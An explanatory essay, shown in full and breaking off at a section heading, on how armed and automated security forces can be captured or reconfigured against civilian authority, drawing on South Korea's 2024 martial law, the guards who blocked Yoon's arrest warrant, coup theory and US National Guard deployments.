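# Who armed and automated security systems obey: capture of command chains and the safeguards of civilian authority

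## Chains of command, lawful orders and civilian authority

A chain of command is the series of offices through which orders lawfully pass, from the highest authority to the unit that acts. In the United States it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the generals and admirals who command forces around the world, and from them down to squad leaders. Authority belongs to the office rather than the person, so a captain obeys whoever currently holds the colonel's post, and a colonel who retires can no longer give orders. Police forces and prison services have similar chains. Increasingly, the unit at the bottom is an automated security system, meaning a weapon, surveillance or enforcement system in which software performs steps that soldiers, police or officials used to perform.

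Democracies place armed force under civilian authority. This often means only that an elected president or a minister, rather than a general, holds the highest command. In a fuller sense, it means that the law subordinates armed force to elected and judicial institutions, chiefly legislatures and courts, and not just to the head of the executive. The two senses usually agree, but they conflict when a president orders what a court has forbidden or sends troops where the legislature has not agreed to send them. An army that carries out such an order is obeying its civilian chief but is outside civilian control in the fuller sense.

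Legislatures and courts have a practical weakness in such a conflict because they are outside the chain of command. A judge cannot instruct a platoon directly, so a ruling normally reaches it through the same officials whose orders the ruling restrains.

### America, Germany and China

The American constitution divides authority over the armed forces between two branches. Dan Maurer, a law professor and former army lawyer, goes through the division clause by clause in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*. The president is commander in chief, a title the text does not define. Congress declares war, funds the forces and writes their rules, including their criminal code. The Senate confirms many of the president's nominees for senior officer posts. In peacetime the president cannot dismiss an officer unless a court-martial has convicted him, but for many purposes it is enough to move the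 officer out of his post and put in someone more compliant.

Maurer found no court decision on a general's relationship to a president whose order may be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has only hinted at the problem, when it held in 1842 that an officer cannot choose which of his superiors' rules to follow, since that would risk "a complete disorganization of both the army and navy".

The oaths do not settle the question either. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted soldiers swear the same, but add that they will obey the president and the officers above them, according to regulations and military law. In *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026) quotes Mark Hertling, a retired general, who thinks the officers' oath leaves out the president deliberately because officers are meant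 to act as circuit breakers. In the longer article, Maurer doubts that a general can learn from the oath when he may disobey.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the armed forces (Bundeswehr) may deploy abroad only with the consent of parliament (Bundestag), which should in principle be given in advance. The ruling underlined the Bundeswehr's character as a "parliamentary army", a phrase repeated in the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr*. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) later held that the requirement applies once there is a concrete expectation that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict, and that judges fully review whether this condition is met. A further judgment, summarised in the court's *On the scope of the requirement of parliamentary approval for deployments* (2015), extended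 the requirement to every armed deployment abroad, however small. When danger is imminent, the government may temporarily act without parliament's consent.

The requirement for parliamentary approval applies even when a NATO ally is attacked, although alliance obligations leave members little political room to refuse, according to the Bundestag's *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad*. The German arrangement differs from the American one in who checks that a deployment is authorized. Parliament and government contest the question in court, ideally before troops leave, so individual soldiers do not have to work out whether the Bundestag voted.

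China's arrangement leaves little room for such a dispute. The People's Liberation Army takes its orders from the Central Military Commission. There are formally two commissions, one of the Chinese Communist Party and one of the state, but in practice they have the same members and the same chairman, Xi Jinping. The chairman of the state commission formally answers to the national legislature, but the party's constitution gives the party absolute leadership over the army, and soldiers swear to obey the party.

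ACOUP's *Collections*, a historian's essay on American civil-military relations, describes the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between "objective" control, under which the military serves civilian authority as a whole, and "subjective" control, under which it serves one party or group within that authority. Huntington thought that a professional officer corps would secure objective control. The essay disputes this with the strong counterexample of Germany. Few officer corps had a higher professional reputation than the German one, yet it helped a single faction take over the state. The essay attributes the American record to a bargain in which officers stay out of domestic politics and politicians do not use them in it. This arrangement depends on both sides keeping to it.

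### The duty to obey and its limit

Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code that Congress wrote for the armed forces, a soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command commits a crime that can be punished by death in wartime. An order is lawful, roughly, when the person giving it has the authority to do so, it serves a military duty, and it does not conflict with higher law or the recipient's own rights. Courts presume that an order meets these conditions. A soldier who disobeys because she thinks otherwise risks punishment, and a military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), edited by three military-law specialists, collects the relevant legal texts.

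The presumption does not apply to a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that an ordinary person would clearly see is illegal. A soldier must refuse such an order. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked. The best-known American case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whose men killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley pleaded that he had orders. According to the defence journal War on the Rocks, the court answered that even the most ignorant man in the army would have known that slaughtering defenceless civilians was illegal.

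American military law puts only indirect pressure on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. Maurer points out that it contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no crime of failing to refuse one. But a soldier who carries out an atrocity is liable for the atrocity itself, and under the court-martial rules he cannot plead orders if he knew them to be unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

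This leaves a wide range of orders that are unlawful but not obviously so. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) argues that soldiers judging an order may consider only some of the legal limits on government, notably those it calls dignity constraints, and that courts have not let them test the other limits by disobeying. Among other cases, it cites that of Michael New, an army medic who in 1995 refused to wear United Nations insignia, argued that his deployment to Macedonia was illegal, and lost in every court that heard him.

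For civilian authority, these middle cases probably matter more than the atrocity cases. An order that overrides a legislature or a court can look like routine work, such as guarding a building or closing a road. It may be wrong because a vote never took place or because a court issued a ruling two hours earlier, and the soldier on the road can see neither. Maurer knows of no study of the question, but he thinks from his own service that soldiers are least likely to doubt an order when it comes from high above them, concerns a familiar task and comes from someone they trust. Those conditions would make it easier for a commander to use soldiers to get around a court.

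Under army doctrine, a soldier who doubts an order can ask for clarification and, if there is time, a lawyer's advice. But the executive appoints the military's top lawyers and can remove them. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the army and the air force, on the ground that they would be "roadblocks". The criminal law also puts a private who refuses a sergeant at greater risk of punishment than a top general who refuses the president directly. Article 90 covers the commands of a "superior commissioned officer", and the president is not one, so Maurer concludes that the general faces little prospect of punishment.

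Telling soldiers to refuse more orders would also weaken civilian control, because the army would be deciding for itself which of the president's orders violate the constitution. Maurer grants that officers are poorly equipped to reach such legal conclusions, and that they may undermine their own legitimacy by stepping in to save the public from its elected leaders. He therefore proposes narrow remedies. One is a statute protecting senior commanders who defy an order in limited circumstances. Another, in the 2026 article, is a legal definition of "unlawful order" that would include orders contrary to the constitutional powers of the separate branches. That definition would help soldiers recognize at least some of the unlawful orders in the broad middle, but it would not help them learn of a court ruling issued the same day.

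Even repeating the existing rule has become contentious. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. President Trump accused them of seditious conspiracy, and the Pentagon moved to demote one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. A federal judge blocked the demotion in February 2026. The Arizona Daily Star's *Pentagon* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Florence Pan called the message a textbook example of what the military academies teach. The block was still in force in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

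### Capture and reconfiguration

Capture means gaining the obedience of an existing command chain for ends that its lawful authority has not approved. In March 1783, a faction of Congress that wanted a stronger central government attempted something close to it. The Continental Army was at Newburgh, New York, the war was nearly over, and the officers were largely unpaid. The faction encouraged their anger to put pressure on everyone else. Anonymous letters called a meeting and threatened that the army would refuse to disband. ACOUP stresses that a losing side in Congress was inviting the army to intervene in its favor, rather than the army lining up against Congress. George Washington called his own meeting, arrived unexpectedly, and persuaded the officers not to go through with the threat.

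A mutiny breaks the chain of command, while a captured chain still works but serves the wrong ends. Article 94 of the military code covers soldiers who, intending to override lawful military authority, together refuse orders or cause a disturbance. Soldiers of the same Continental Army mutinied in Pennsylvania later in 1783.

Reconfiguration means changing who may give orders, how units recognise orders or what limits apply to them. On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, German soldiers began to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. Their previous oath had been to people and fatherland. The defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered the change that day, and a law to support it followed on 20 August. With the new oath in place, nobody had to win over each regiment separately, because Hitler's orders came in proper form from the person the soldiers had sworn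 to obey, and an officer who refused them was breaking the rules.

A lawful reorganisation may change just as much. Through the National Security Act of 1947 and its 1949 amendments, Congress put the American armed services under a single civilian secretary and barred the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, from commanding troops. Unlike Blomberg when he introduced his oath, Congress was entitled to make the change, and it did so openly, before anyone had to obey the new arrangement.

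### Four questions and an invented case

How easily someone can capture or reconfigure a chain of command depends on the answers to four questions:

- Whose orders count?
- How does the unit recognise an order?
- Which orders does it refuse?
- Who can change those answers?

Suppose a city's security force has a patrol-drone unit, and a crowd has filled the main square. At two o'clock a court forbids the authorities to clear it. At ten past two the unit's commander, on instructions from superiors, orders the unit to clear it anyway.

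Suppose the drones are under repair and the order goes to guards on foot. In law the court's ruling prevails over the commander's order, but the guards hear only the commander on the radio, and they recognise the order by his voice and call sign. Clearing a square is ordinary police work, so the presumption of lawfulness covers it, and a guard who has heard nothing of the ruling will very likely go ahead. But someone in the square can show him the ruling on a phone. Under rules like the American ones, he can then no longer claim that he acted in ignorance. Once he knows of the ruling, he can also query the order, stall, or do the job badly. The commander needs dozens of guards to comply, and although he can replace the unwilling ones, that takes hours and people notice.

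With a remotely operated drone, a person still steers the machine and makes each decision to use force. The operator therefore still has the full duty to refuse illegal orders, but is in a worse position to carry it out. The operator sits in a control room, sees the square through a camera, and has only the chain of command's account of why the order is proper. Maurer uses a drone operator to show how little the manual's tests catch, since the order has come down the chain, relates to a mission, and violates none of the operator's own rights. If one operator with a few drones can do the work of thirty guards, the commander also needs to find only one willing person. Recognizing who is giving an order is now partly technical, too, because the control link accepts commands from anyone with the right credentials. Authentication checks that an order comes from the person or office named as its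 source, but an authenticated order can still be illegal.

Automated systems differ in how much a person still does between the order and the act. In intermediate designs, software picks the targets and a person approves each one or has some seconds to veto it. The most automated design is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action (the Pentagon's directive on such weapons uses much the same definition). If a drone has that capacity, the commander's order becomes a set of parameters that specify the area, the start time and the amount of force. The software checks the commander's credentials, compares the parameters with its stored limits and proceeds.

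The court's ruling now constrains the drones only if someone with access has entered it in their software, for instance as a prohibited zone over the square. The drones will then stay out more reliably than a frightened guard who wants to keep his job. If nobody has entered the ruling, people in the square cannot stop the drones by showing it to them, and the decision to refuse falls to the commander and the technicians who set the machines up, provided they have heard of the ruling. Changing what the guards would refuse meant replacing people in the unit, but anyone with the administrator's password can delete the drones' prohibited zone, perhaps in less than a minute, from a room that no journalist is watching.

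## South Korea, 2024 and 2025: soldiers at parliament and guards against a court warrant

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, where members were gathering to overrule him. The soldiers had much the same difficulty as the guards in the invented square. Their orders came from the right people in the right form, but the Assembly overrode those orders by a vote while some of the soldiers were still on the road. A month later a court issued a warrant to detain Yoon, and his bodyguards blocked the officers who came to carry it out.

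Yoon, a conservative elected in 2022, faced an assembly with an opposition majority that rejected his budget and kept impeaching his officials. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. The president must lift it if a majority of all assembly members, 151 of 300, demand it. Because the opposition held a majority, the decree could last only if someone stopped those members from meeting to vote.

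### Appointments and private meetings

By later accounts, Yoon told a small dinner of security officials in late March 2024 that he meant to declare martial law soon. Shin Won-sik, then the defence minister, objected. Afterwards, hoping to prevent it, he contacted Kim Yong-hyun, head of the Presidential Security Service (the president's bodyguard), and Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command (the military's internal security agency). But both men had attended the same high school as Yoon, and prosecutors later counted about ten meetings from March onward at which Yoon discussed martial law with Kim, Yeo and others. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and made Kim defence minister.

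At Kim's confirmation hearing, opposition members asked whether he would recommend martial law. He called such talk out of date and asked whether they thought the army would even follow such an order. His appointment followed normal procedure, since a South Korean president may choose his defence minister and the assembly can do little more than question the nominee.

In September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five commanders, and its judgment is the best account of the planning. According to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"* (최, 2026), Yeo had written notes about arresting 14 prominent people, running detention sites and taking the servers of the National Election Commission, where Yoon hoped to find proof of election fraud. Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, whose Capital Defense Command guards Seoul, had a note from the day before the decree about using a counter-terrorism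 unit to seal the assembly.

Noh Sang-won, a civilian who had once led the Defense Intelligence Command, helped plan the operation against the election commission. He worked out the arrests of election staff with Kim and the command's head at the time, Moon Sang-ho. One preparatory meeting took place in a hamburger restaurant two days before the decree. Noh held no office that allowed him to relay orders lawfully, so his influence depended on the minister's trust and on officers' willingness to treat him as if he spoke for the minister.

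### The night of 3 to 4 December

Yoon called eleven cabinet members to his office that evening. Several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, have testified that he informed them of his decision and invited no discussion. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) adds that he called nine others too late or not at all. Prosecutors believe he first wanted only six people there and sent for more when Han suggested a formal meeting. Yoon testified that he had planned a meeting from the start. The courts acquitted him of perjury over that claim, and The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that the acquittal became final in November 2026.

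At 22:27 Yoon declared martial law on television. Operational orders normally go from the president to the defence minister, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then the commands. Kim bypassed the chairman. He convened the commanders by video link, warned them that he would treat disobedience as insubordination, and told Lee and the special forces commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, to send troops to the assembly. Soldiers from Moon's intelligence command were inside the election commission's offices within minutes of the broadcast.

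Kim chose the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, as martial-law commander. Park testified that he had learned of martial law from the president's broadcast. He was nominally in charge of martial law but apparently did not direct the soldiers. The court found too little evidence that he had joined in the planning, and no proof that he had ordered the special forces or Lee's troops to parliament.

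A proclamation in Park's name, effective from 23:00, banned all political activity, including the assembly's. The constitution gives a president no such power over the legislature. The police had been letting members through the gates for a time, but Park asked the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to close them. After checking the proclamation, the police turned everyone away.

The special forces came by helicopter, and Lee's command controlled the restricted airspace over the capital. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer there, has testified that he withheld clearance because nobody could answer his routine question about what the flights were for. Army headquarters approved the flights after about 40 minutes, and the first helicopters landed shortly before midnight.

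At 23:47, by the prosecution's timing, Lee ordered Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led the command's 1st Security Group, to control access to the assembly. By then, members were climbing the fence, some filming themselves, and their staff were piling furniture against the doors. Soldiers of the 707th Special Missions Group broke windows to get in. The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports the conviction of the group's commander, Kim Hyun-tae, whom prosecutors also accused of having the building's power cut.

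As the members assembled, Yoon began telephoning commanders himself, giving orders outside the usual chain of command. CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that, according to the indictment, he told Kwak to get inside quickly because the assembly did not yet have its quorum, and told Lee that the troops could shoot if they had to. The court accepted that Yoon told Lee to send men into the chamber to carry members out one by one, and that Lee passed on an order to remove them.

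Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the intelligence service. Hong has testified that the president told him to round everyone up and to support Yeo's agency. Every general knows the president's voice, so a telephone order from him is easy to recognise, but its wording is hard to prove afterwards. Kim later claimed that the troops had been after "agents" (*yowon*), not "lawmakers" (*uiwon*).

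The assembly opened its session at about 00:48, and at 01:02 all 190 members present voted to end martial law. According to the special prosecutor's account in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *"서강대교 넘지 말라"했던 '무죄' 조성현···종합특검선 "불법계엄 알고도 국회에 병력" 기소*, a major who had reached the northern end of the Seogang Bridge with reinforcements asked Colonel Cho two minutes after the vote what his mission was. Cho answered that they had to pull everyone out of the assembly. About twenty minutes later, he told the major that something was wrong and that the unit should wait nearby and stay out. The troops already at the parliament were withdrawing by then. Yoon kept martial law in force for about three more hours, until the cabinet lifted it at 04:30.

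Several people had slowed the operation, though not all for equally good reasons. Lee told his men to go unarmed. Park refused the special forces permission to use tasers and blank rounds, and the judges counted this in his favour. At the parliament, soldiers who could have forced the doors of the chamber mostly pushed, argued and stood around. The court attributed the lack of serious violence to citizens' resistance and to the passive way field commanders and soldiers carried out their task. The Constitutional Court had given the same two reasons in April 2025, when it removed Yoon from office.

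### The guards at the residence

The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers. He ignored three summonses from the Corruption Investigation Office, which investigates senior officials, and at the end of the month a Seoul court issued a warrant for his detention. When investigators and police came to the presidential residence on 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked the way with vehicles and linked arms. The investigators gave up after more than five hours.

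On 3 January, a guard who wanted a legal reason to keep blocking the warrant could find one in the arguments of Yoon's lawyers. They maintained that the agency had no authority to investigate insurrection, and that the residence was a military facility that nobody could search without the consent of the security chief, Park Jong-jun. The Supreme Court rejected both points in July 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *[Breaking] Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*, it held that the agency had come upon the insurrection allegations while lawfully investigating an abuse of power, and that the chief had given no valid ground for refusing. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reports that the court also held that human-chain drills and barbed wire were not legitimate security work.

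The chief of the security service told his guards to ignore the court's warrant. Acting President Choi Sang-mok, the only official who could have overruled him while Yoon was suspended, did not order the service to step aside.

Over the next twelve days the guards' position became much weaker. The court dismissed the lawyers' objection to the warrant on 5 January and renewed the warrant two days later. The defence ministry made clear that it did not want soldiers used against the investigators, which removed the army unit at the residence from the line of guards. On 10 January Park Jong-jun resigned and went to the police for questioning. His deputy, Kim Seong-hun, wanted to keep resisting, but some of his own managers were by now calling on him to step down.

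The investigators then wrote to the service, warning that anyone who obstructed the warrant could face prosecution, dismissal and the loss of a pension. They also said that nobody would suffer for disobeying an order to obstruct it. On 15 January they came back with some 3,000 police officers, who climbed over the barricades with ladders. Most of the guards stayed in their quarters or let them pass. Politicians from Yoon's party joined the human wall at the gate that morning, and prosecutors have since charged four of them (최, 2026, *"홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). Investigators had Yoon in custody by about half past ten.

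### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a general explanation for such sudden changes in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of why some military coups succeed and others fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that backing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each unit therefore tries to guess what the others will do, knowing that they are doing the same. Soldiers may have firm political opinions, but according to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh sees them as quick to join whoever seems to be winning.

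The table gives invented payoffs for a unit that receives a doubtful order from a president. Singh's argument depends only on the first and last rows. The middle row represents what many of the soldiers in Seoul did.

| The unit's choice | Most other units back the president | Most other units hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Obey promptly | 3 | −5 |
| Obey slowly | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse openly | −3 | 2 |

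If the unit puts the chance that the others will back the president at *p*, prompt obedience is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, and open refusal is worth 2 − 5*p*. If these were the only choices, the unit would obey whenever *p* was above 7/13, about 54 percent. The two stable outcomes are that everyone obeys and that everyone refuses, and a small change in expectations near the threshold can move a whole army from one to the other.

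Slow obedience is worth *p*. It is better than refusal when *p* is above one third, and better than prompt obedience when *p* is below five sevenths, about 71 percent. With these numbers, a unit that is quite unsure about the others should obey slowly.

On this account, a plotter's main task is to make success look settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". Seizing a radio station helps because a broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning that every unit hears the message and knows that all the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the theory to the political scientist Michael Chwe.

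Rank matters because it determines how plotters can reach everyone else. Generals at the top can call a meeting and present the coup as already decided. Colonels in the middle command troops but have to persuade their equals, usually by taking control of visible targets and broadcasting. Sergeants and junior officers lack both the standing and the access to meetings. In Singh's data on coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, roughly two thirds of attempts from the top succeeded, compared with about two in five from the middle and fewer than one in three from the bottom. The analyst Mitchell Sutton praises the quality of the dataset and Singh's interviews in Ghana with people who had taken part in coups or watched them.

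These rates do not show that rank causes success, because plotters choose when to move, and generals may wait for better odds than desperate sergeants can. The economist Francesco Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate of coups measures how much risk plotters will accept for the prize, and that this is why it stays near one half. Yoon's case fits the data only loosely, since he already held the office that plotters usually want. Still, he had the defence minister, the army chief and the commanders of the right units, which is more than most plotters in Singh's top group could count on.

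### Expectations or belief in the constitution

The rival explanation is that the soldiers held back because they thought the order was wrong. In the table, that belief raises the payoff from refusing, whatever the others do. If it adds 2, the unit refuses openly whenever *p* is below two thirds instead of one third. If it adds more than 6, the unit refuses even when it is certain that everyone else will obey. A soldier with a belief that strong should refuse early and keep refusing, while a soldier in Singh's game should change sides on news about the others.

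The generals behaved as Singh would expect. At half past ten, the president, the minister and everyone in the video meeting seemed to be on the same side, and the commanders sent their troops.

Yoon then lost control of what the public could see. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, faced charges of passing on an order to cut power and water to news outlets critical of the government, but the television channels stayed on the air. Soldiers and their families could watch members of parliament climb the fence and then vote. The live broadcast made the unanimous vote common knowledge, since viewers knew that others were watching too. The operation fell apart within half an hour of the vote.

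The timing is weak evidence of the officers' motives, because the vote also changed what the law required. Until 01:02, a soldier could tell himself that the president had declared an emergency and that the question was above his rank. Once the vote passed, the constitution plainly required Yoon to end the emergency. That gave officers a reason to turn back whether they cared only about winning or only about the constitution.

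Colonel Cho's case shows how hard it is to tell refusal from a late change of sides. The first special prosecutor concluded that he responded passively to Lee, then refused him, and helped decisively to end martial law early. The defence ministry gave Cho a medal in September 2025. A second special prosecutor looked at the 20 minutes around the vote, concluded that Cho had changed sides once he knew the result, and charged him in August 2026 with playing a key role in the insurrection.

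Cho denies giving the order to pull everyone out. OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문* reports from his first hearing in November that he had asked Lee to reconsider the order to remove members. His lawyer also told the court that the confusion had made it hard to judge which parts of Lee's instructions were illegal, and that Cho had assumed there was some special situation inside the building. The presiding judge asked Cho why, in that case, he thought citizens were blocking the doors against his men.

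The hours before the vote are better evidence that soldiers acted on belief. Soldiers who cared only about who was likely to win should have moved fast while the president still seemed strong, and many did not. But conscience is only one possible reason. Some soldiers did not know why they were there, because Yeo had told commanders two days earlier to prepare for a serious incident with North Korea's rubbish-carrying balloons. Others met a crowd and did not want to hurt anyone, which requires no view of the constitution. Most of the testimony about conscience also comes from people who risked prison when they gave it, so they had a reason to present their motives favorably.

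Shin is probably the best example of someone who acted on belief. At the dinner in March, he objected directly to the president when he had nothing to gain, more than eight months before anyone could guess the outcome.

The standoff at the residence supports Singh's argument more clearly. A valid warrant existed on both 3 January and 15 January, so respect for courts alone cannot explain why the guards blocked the first attempt and allowed the second. On 3 January the guards stood arm in arm in front of their chief, and the first to step out would have done so alone. By 15 January the chief was gone, and everyone in the service knew that everyone else had read the same warning.

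Even here, expectations are only part of the explanation. The 3,000 police officers and the threat to pensions made resisting worse for each guard whatever the others did, and the court's dismissal of the objection answered those with sincere doubts. In the table's terms, I would say the letter lowered the payoff for resisting and, because it went to the whole service, also lowered each guard's estimate of how many others would resist.

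The two episodes suggest that expectations explain when people changed course, and that conviction, where it existed, made them readier to hesitate beforehand. Hesitation was enough in December because the assembly needed only two hours and 35 minutes from the declaration to the vote. Slow compliance is therefore a useful check. It requires little courage from any one soldier, and a superior can seldom prove that it was deliberate. But it depends on many people being needed to carry out an order, so it would disappear if machines replaced them.

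Delay does not always help the law. Choi's failure to instruct the security service was also a form of delay, and it helped Yoon's guards defy a court.

### Sentences and the next night

The courts are now changing the payoffs for any future unit in the same position. By early December 2026 prosecutors had indicted 75 people over martial law, 56 of them for insurrection offences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. The main results so far are these:

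| Defendant and role in December 2024 | Latest sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president: leading an insurrection | Life | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon: obstructing his arrest and related offences | 7 years | Final since July 2026 |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
| Noh Sang-won, former intelligence commander | 18 years | Appeal verdict due 26 January 2027 |
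| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | 15 years, down from 23 | Supreme Court sent the case back in November 2026 |
| Lee Sang-min, interior minister | 9 years, up from 7 | Appeal judgment |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | 12 years | On appeal |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | 18 years | First judgment, September 2026 |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | 15 years | First judgment, September 2026 |
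| Moon Sang-ho, military intelligence | 12 years | First judgment, September 2026 |
| Park An-su, martial-law commander | 10 years | First judgment, September 2026 |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces | 9 years | First judgment, September 2026 |
| Kim Hyun-tae, 707th group | 12 years | First judgment, August 2026 |

Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty for Yoon. *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he told the appeal court he had only meant to warn the opposition against abusing its legislative power. He also has a 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) gives 4 December as the date of the appeal verdict in that case. The seven-year sentence covers the use of the security service against the warrant, the violation of ministers'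 right to deliberate, the falsified decree and an order to delete records from secure military phones.

Kwak received three years less than his subordinate, Kim Hyun-tae. The judges thought Kwak had taken the leading part in the operation at parliament, but he had confessed at the start of the investigation and testified consistently since, and the law on the special prosecutor required a lighter sentence for that. Officers will notice that talking afterwards earned him a shorter sentence. The court also gave some weight to Lee's order to go unarmed, but held that it did not cancel his guilt.

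Courts have been more lenient with lower ranks. Fifteen defendants have been acquitted of insurrection charges at their first trials, including eight former officers linked to a second meeting at the hamburger restaurant. In November 2026 the Supreme Court also narrowed the offence. It considered the decree clearly unconstitutional, but held that a person acts with the purpose of undermining the constitutional order only if he intends that result or is at least willing to accept it, and that knowing it might happen is not enough. The new standard should help soldiers who obeyed in confusion, and it may decide Colonel Cho's case. His prosecution is awkward in any event, because a conviction could lead other officers to conclude that someone who turns back halfway can be given a medal and then indicted a year later.

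Parliament has so far changed the duty to obey less than the rules around it. Article 25 of the law on military service requires soldiers to obey a superior's orders in the course of duty and contains no procedure for refusing. In April 2026, the National Human Rights Commission said the duty should extend only to lawful orders, a limit it thought already followed from Supreme Court case law (오, *인권위 "군인의 복종, 부당한 명령은 거부할 수 있어야"*). By then, members of the assembly had introduced at least 14 bills on the subject (박, *인권위 "위법한 명령 거부 가능해야"...군인 복종의무 개정 촉구*).

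Two narrower reforms did pass. The first closed a gap that had let Park An-su leave the army without facing a disciplinary board. Its members had to be officers senior to the accused, and nobody outranked Park, a four-star general. The minister may now appoint other four-star generals to the board, as 양 explains in *'군 장성 징계법' 국회 본회의 통과*. The second reform, passed in May 2026, makes lessons on the constitution and related laws compulsory for soldiers so that they can better recognise an unlawful order, as Asia Today reports in *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*.

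In June 2026 the defence ministry described a plan for how soldiers could refuse illegal orders. Segye Ilbo's *軍 위법명령에 '브레이크'…이의제기 뒤 거부 가능* reports that a soldier would first raise an objection and could then refuse if the order was clearly illegal. The ministry worried that a broader right to refuse would unsettle the chain of command, and it hoped to have a draft as early as July.

An objection takes time, and on a night like 3 December the delay would be useful. But the objection has to go to someone, and Colonel Cho's immediate superior was Lee, who had written the note about sealing the assembly. The ministry was considering letting a presidential decree set who hears objections and how they decide. A president preparing for martial law could then change the procedure without asking the assembly.

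## American troops in American cities, 2025 and 2026: what courts can stop

In June 2025 President Trump took command of 4,000 California National Guard soldiers from the state's governor and sent them to Los Angeles, where protests against immigration raids had turned violent in places. That autumn he tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. The governors who objected had to persuade a court that the president lacked the power he was using, and then rely on his officials to obey the ruling, whereas the South Korean assembly could end martial law with a vote.

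### Who commands the Guard, and when soldiers may police

The National Guard descends from the state militias. It is organized by state and consists mostly of part-time soldiers. *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement*, a paper for the nonprofit Protect Democracy (Angeloni and Tremitiere, 2026), distinguishes three legal statuses in which a Guard soldier can serve. Two are named after parts of the federal code.

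| Status | Who commands | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | No |
| Title 32 (federal mission, federal money) | Governor | No |
| Title 10 (federal service) | President, through the secretary of defense | Yes |

Moving Guard troops into Title 10 service, which lawyers call federalization, changes their chain of command. The Guard of Washington, D.C., has no governor and always answers to the president.

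The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law, for example by arresting or searching people, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. But the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute, and it almost never has. In practice the Act matters because military lawyers advise commanders on it and states can rely on it in lawsuits.

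The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which allows a state to ask the president for troops to suppress an insurrection on its territory. The president may also use troops without a request if he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He may do the same when violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law, or deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect. Before using troops, he must order those involved to disperse. President Eisenhower used the Act in 1957, after the governor of Arkansas posted the state's Guard at a school in Little Rock to keep black students out. Eisenhower federalized the Guard and sent paratroopers so that the students could attend, as a federal court had ordered.

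Nearly everything in the Act depends on the president's judgment that such a situation exists. A 1792 law let the president call out the militia to enforce federal law only after a federal judge certified that the courts could not cope. George Washington obtained this certification in 1794 before marching against the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt over a tax on spirits. Congress dropped the requirement in 1795. In 1827 the Supreme Court ruled against Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman contesting his fine for ignoring a call-up in the War of 1812. In a passage Maurer quotes, the court wrote that "the law does not provide for any appeal from the judgment of the President."

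In Los Angeles, Trump used a little-known provision, section 12406 of Title 10, instead of the Insurrection Act. It allows a president to federalize the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or if the president is unable "with the regular forces to execute the laws" (Reason, 2025).

### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

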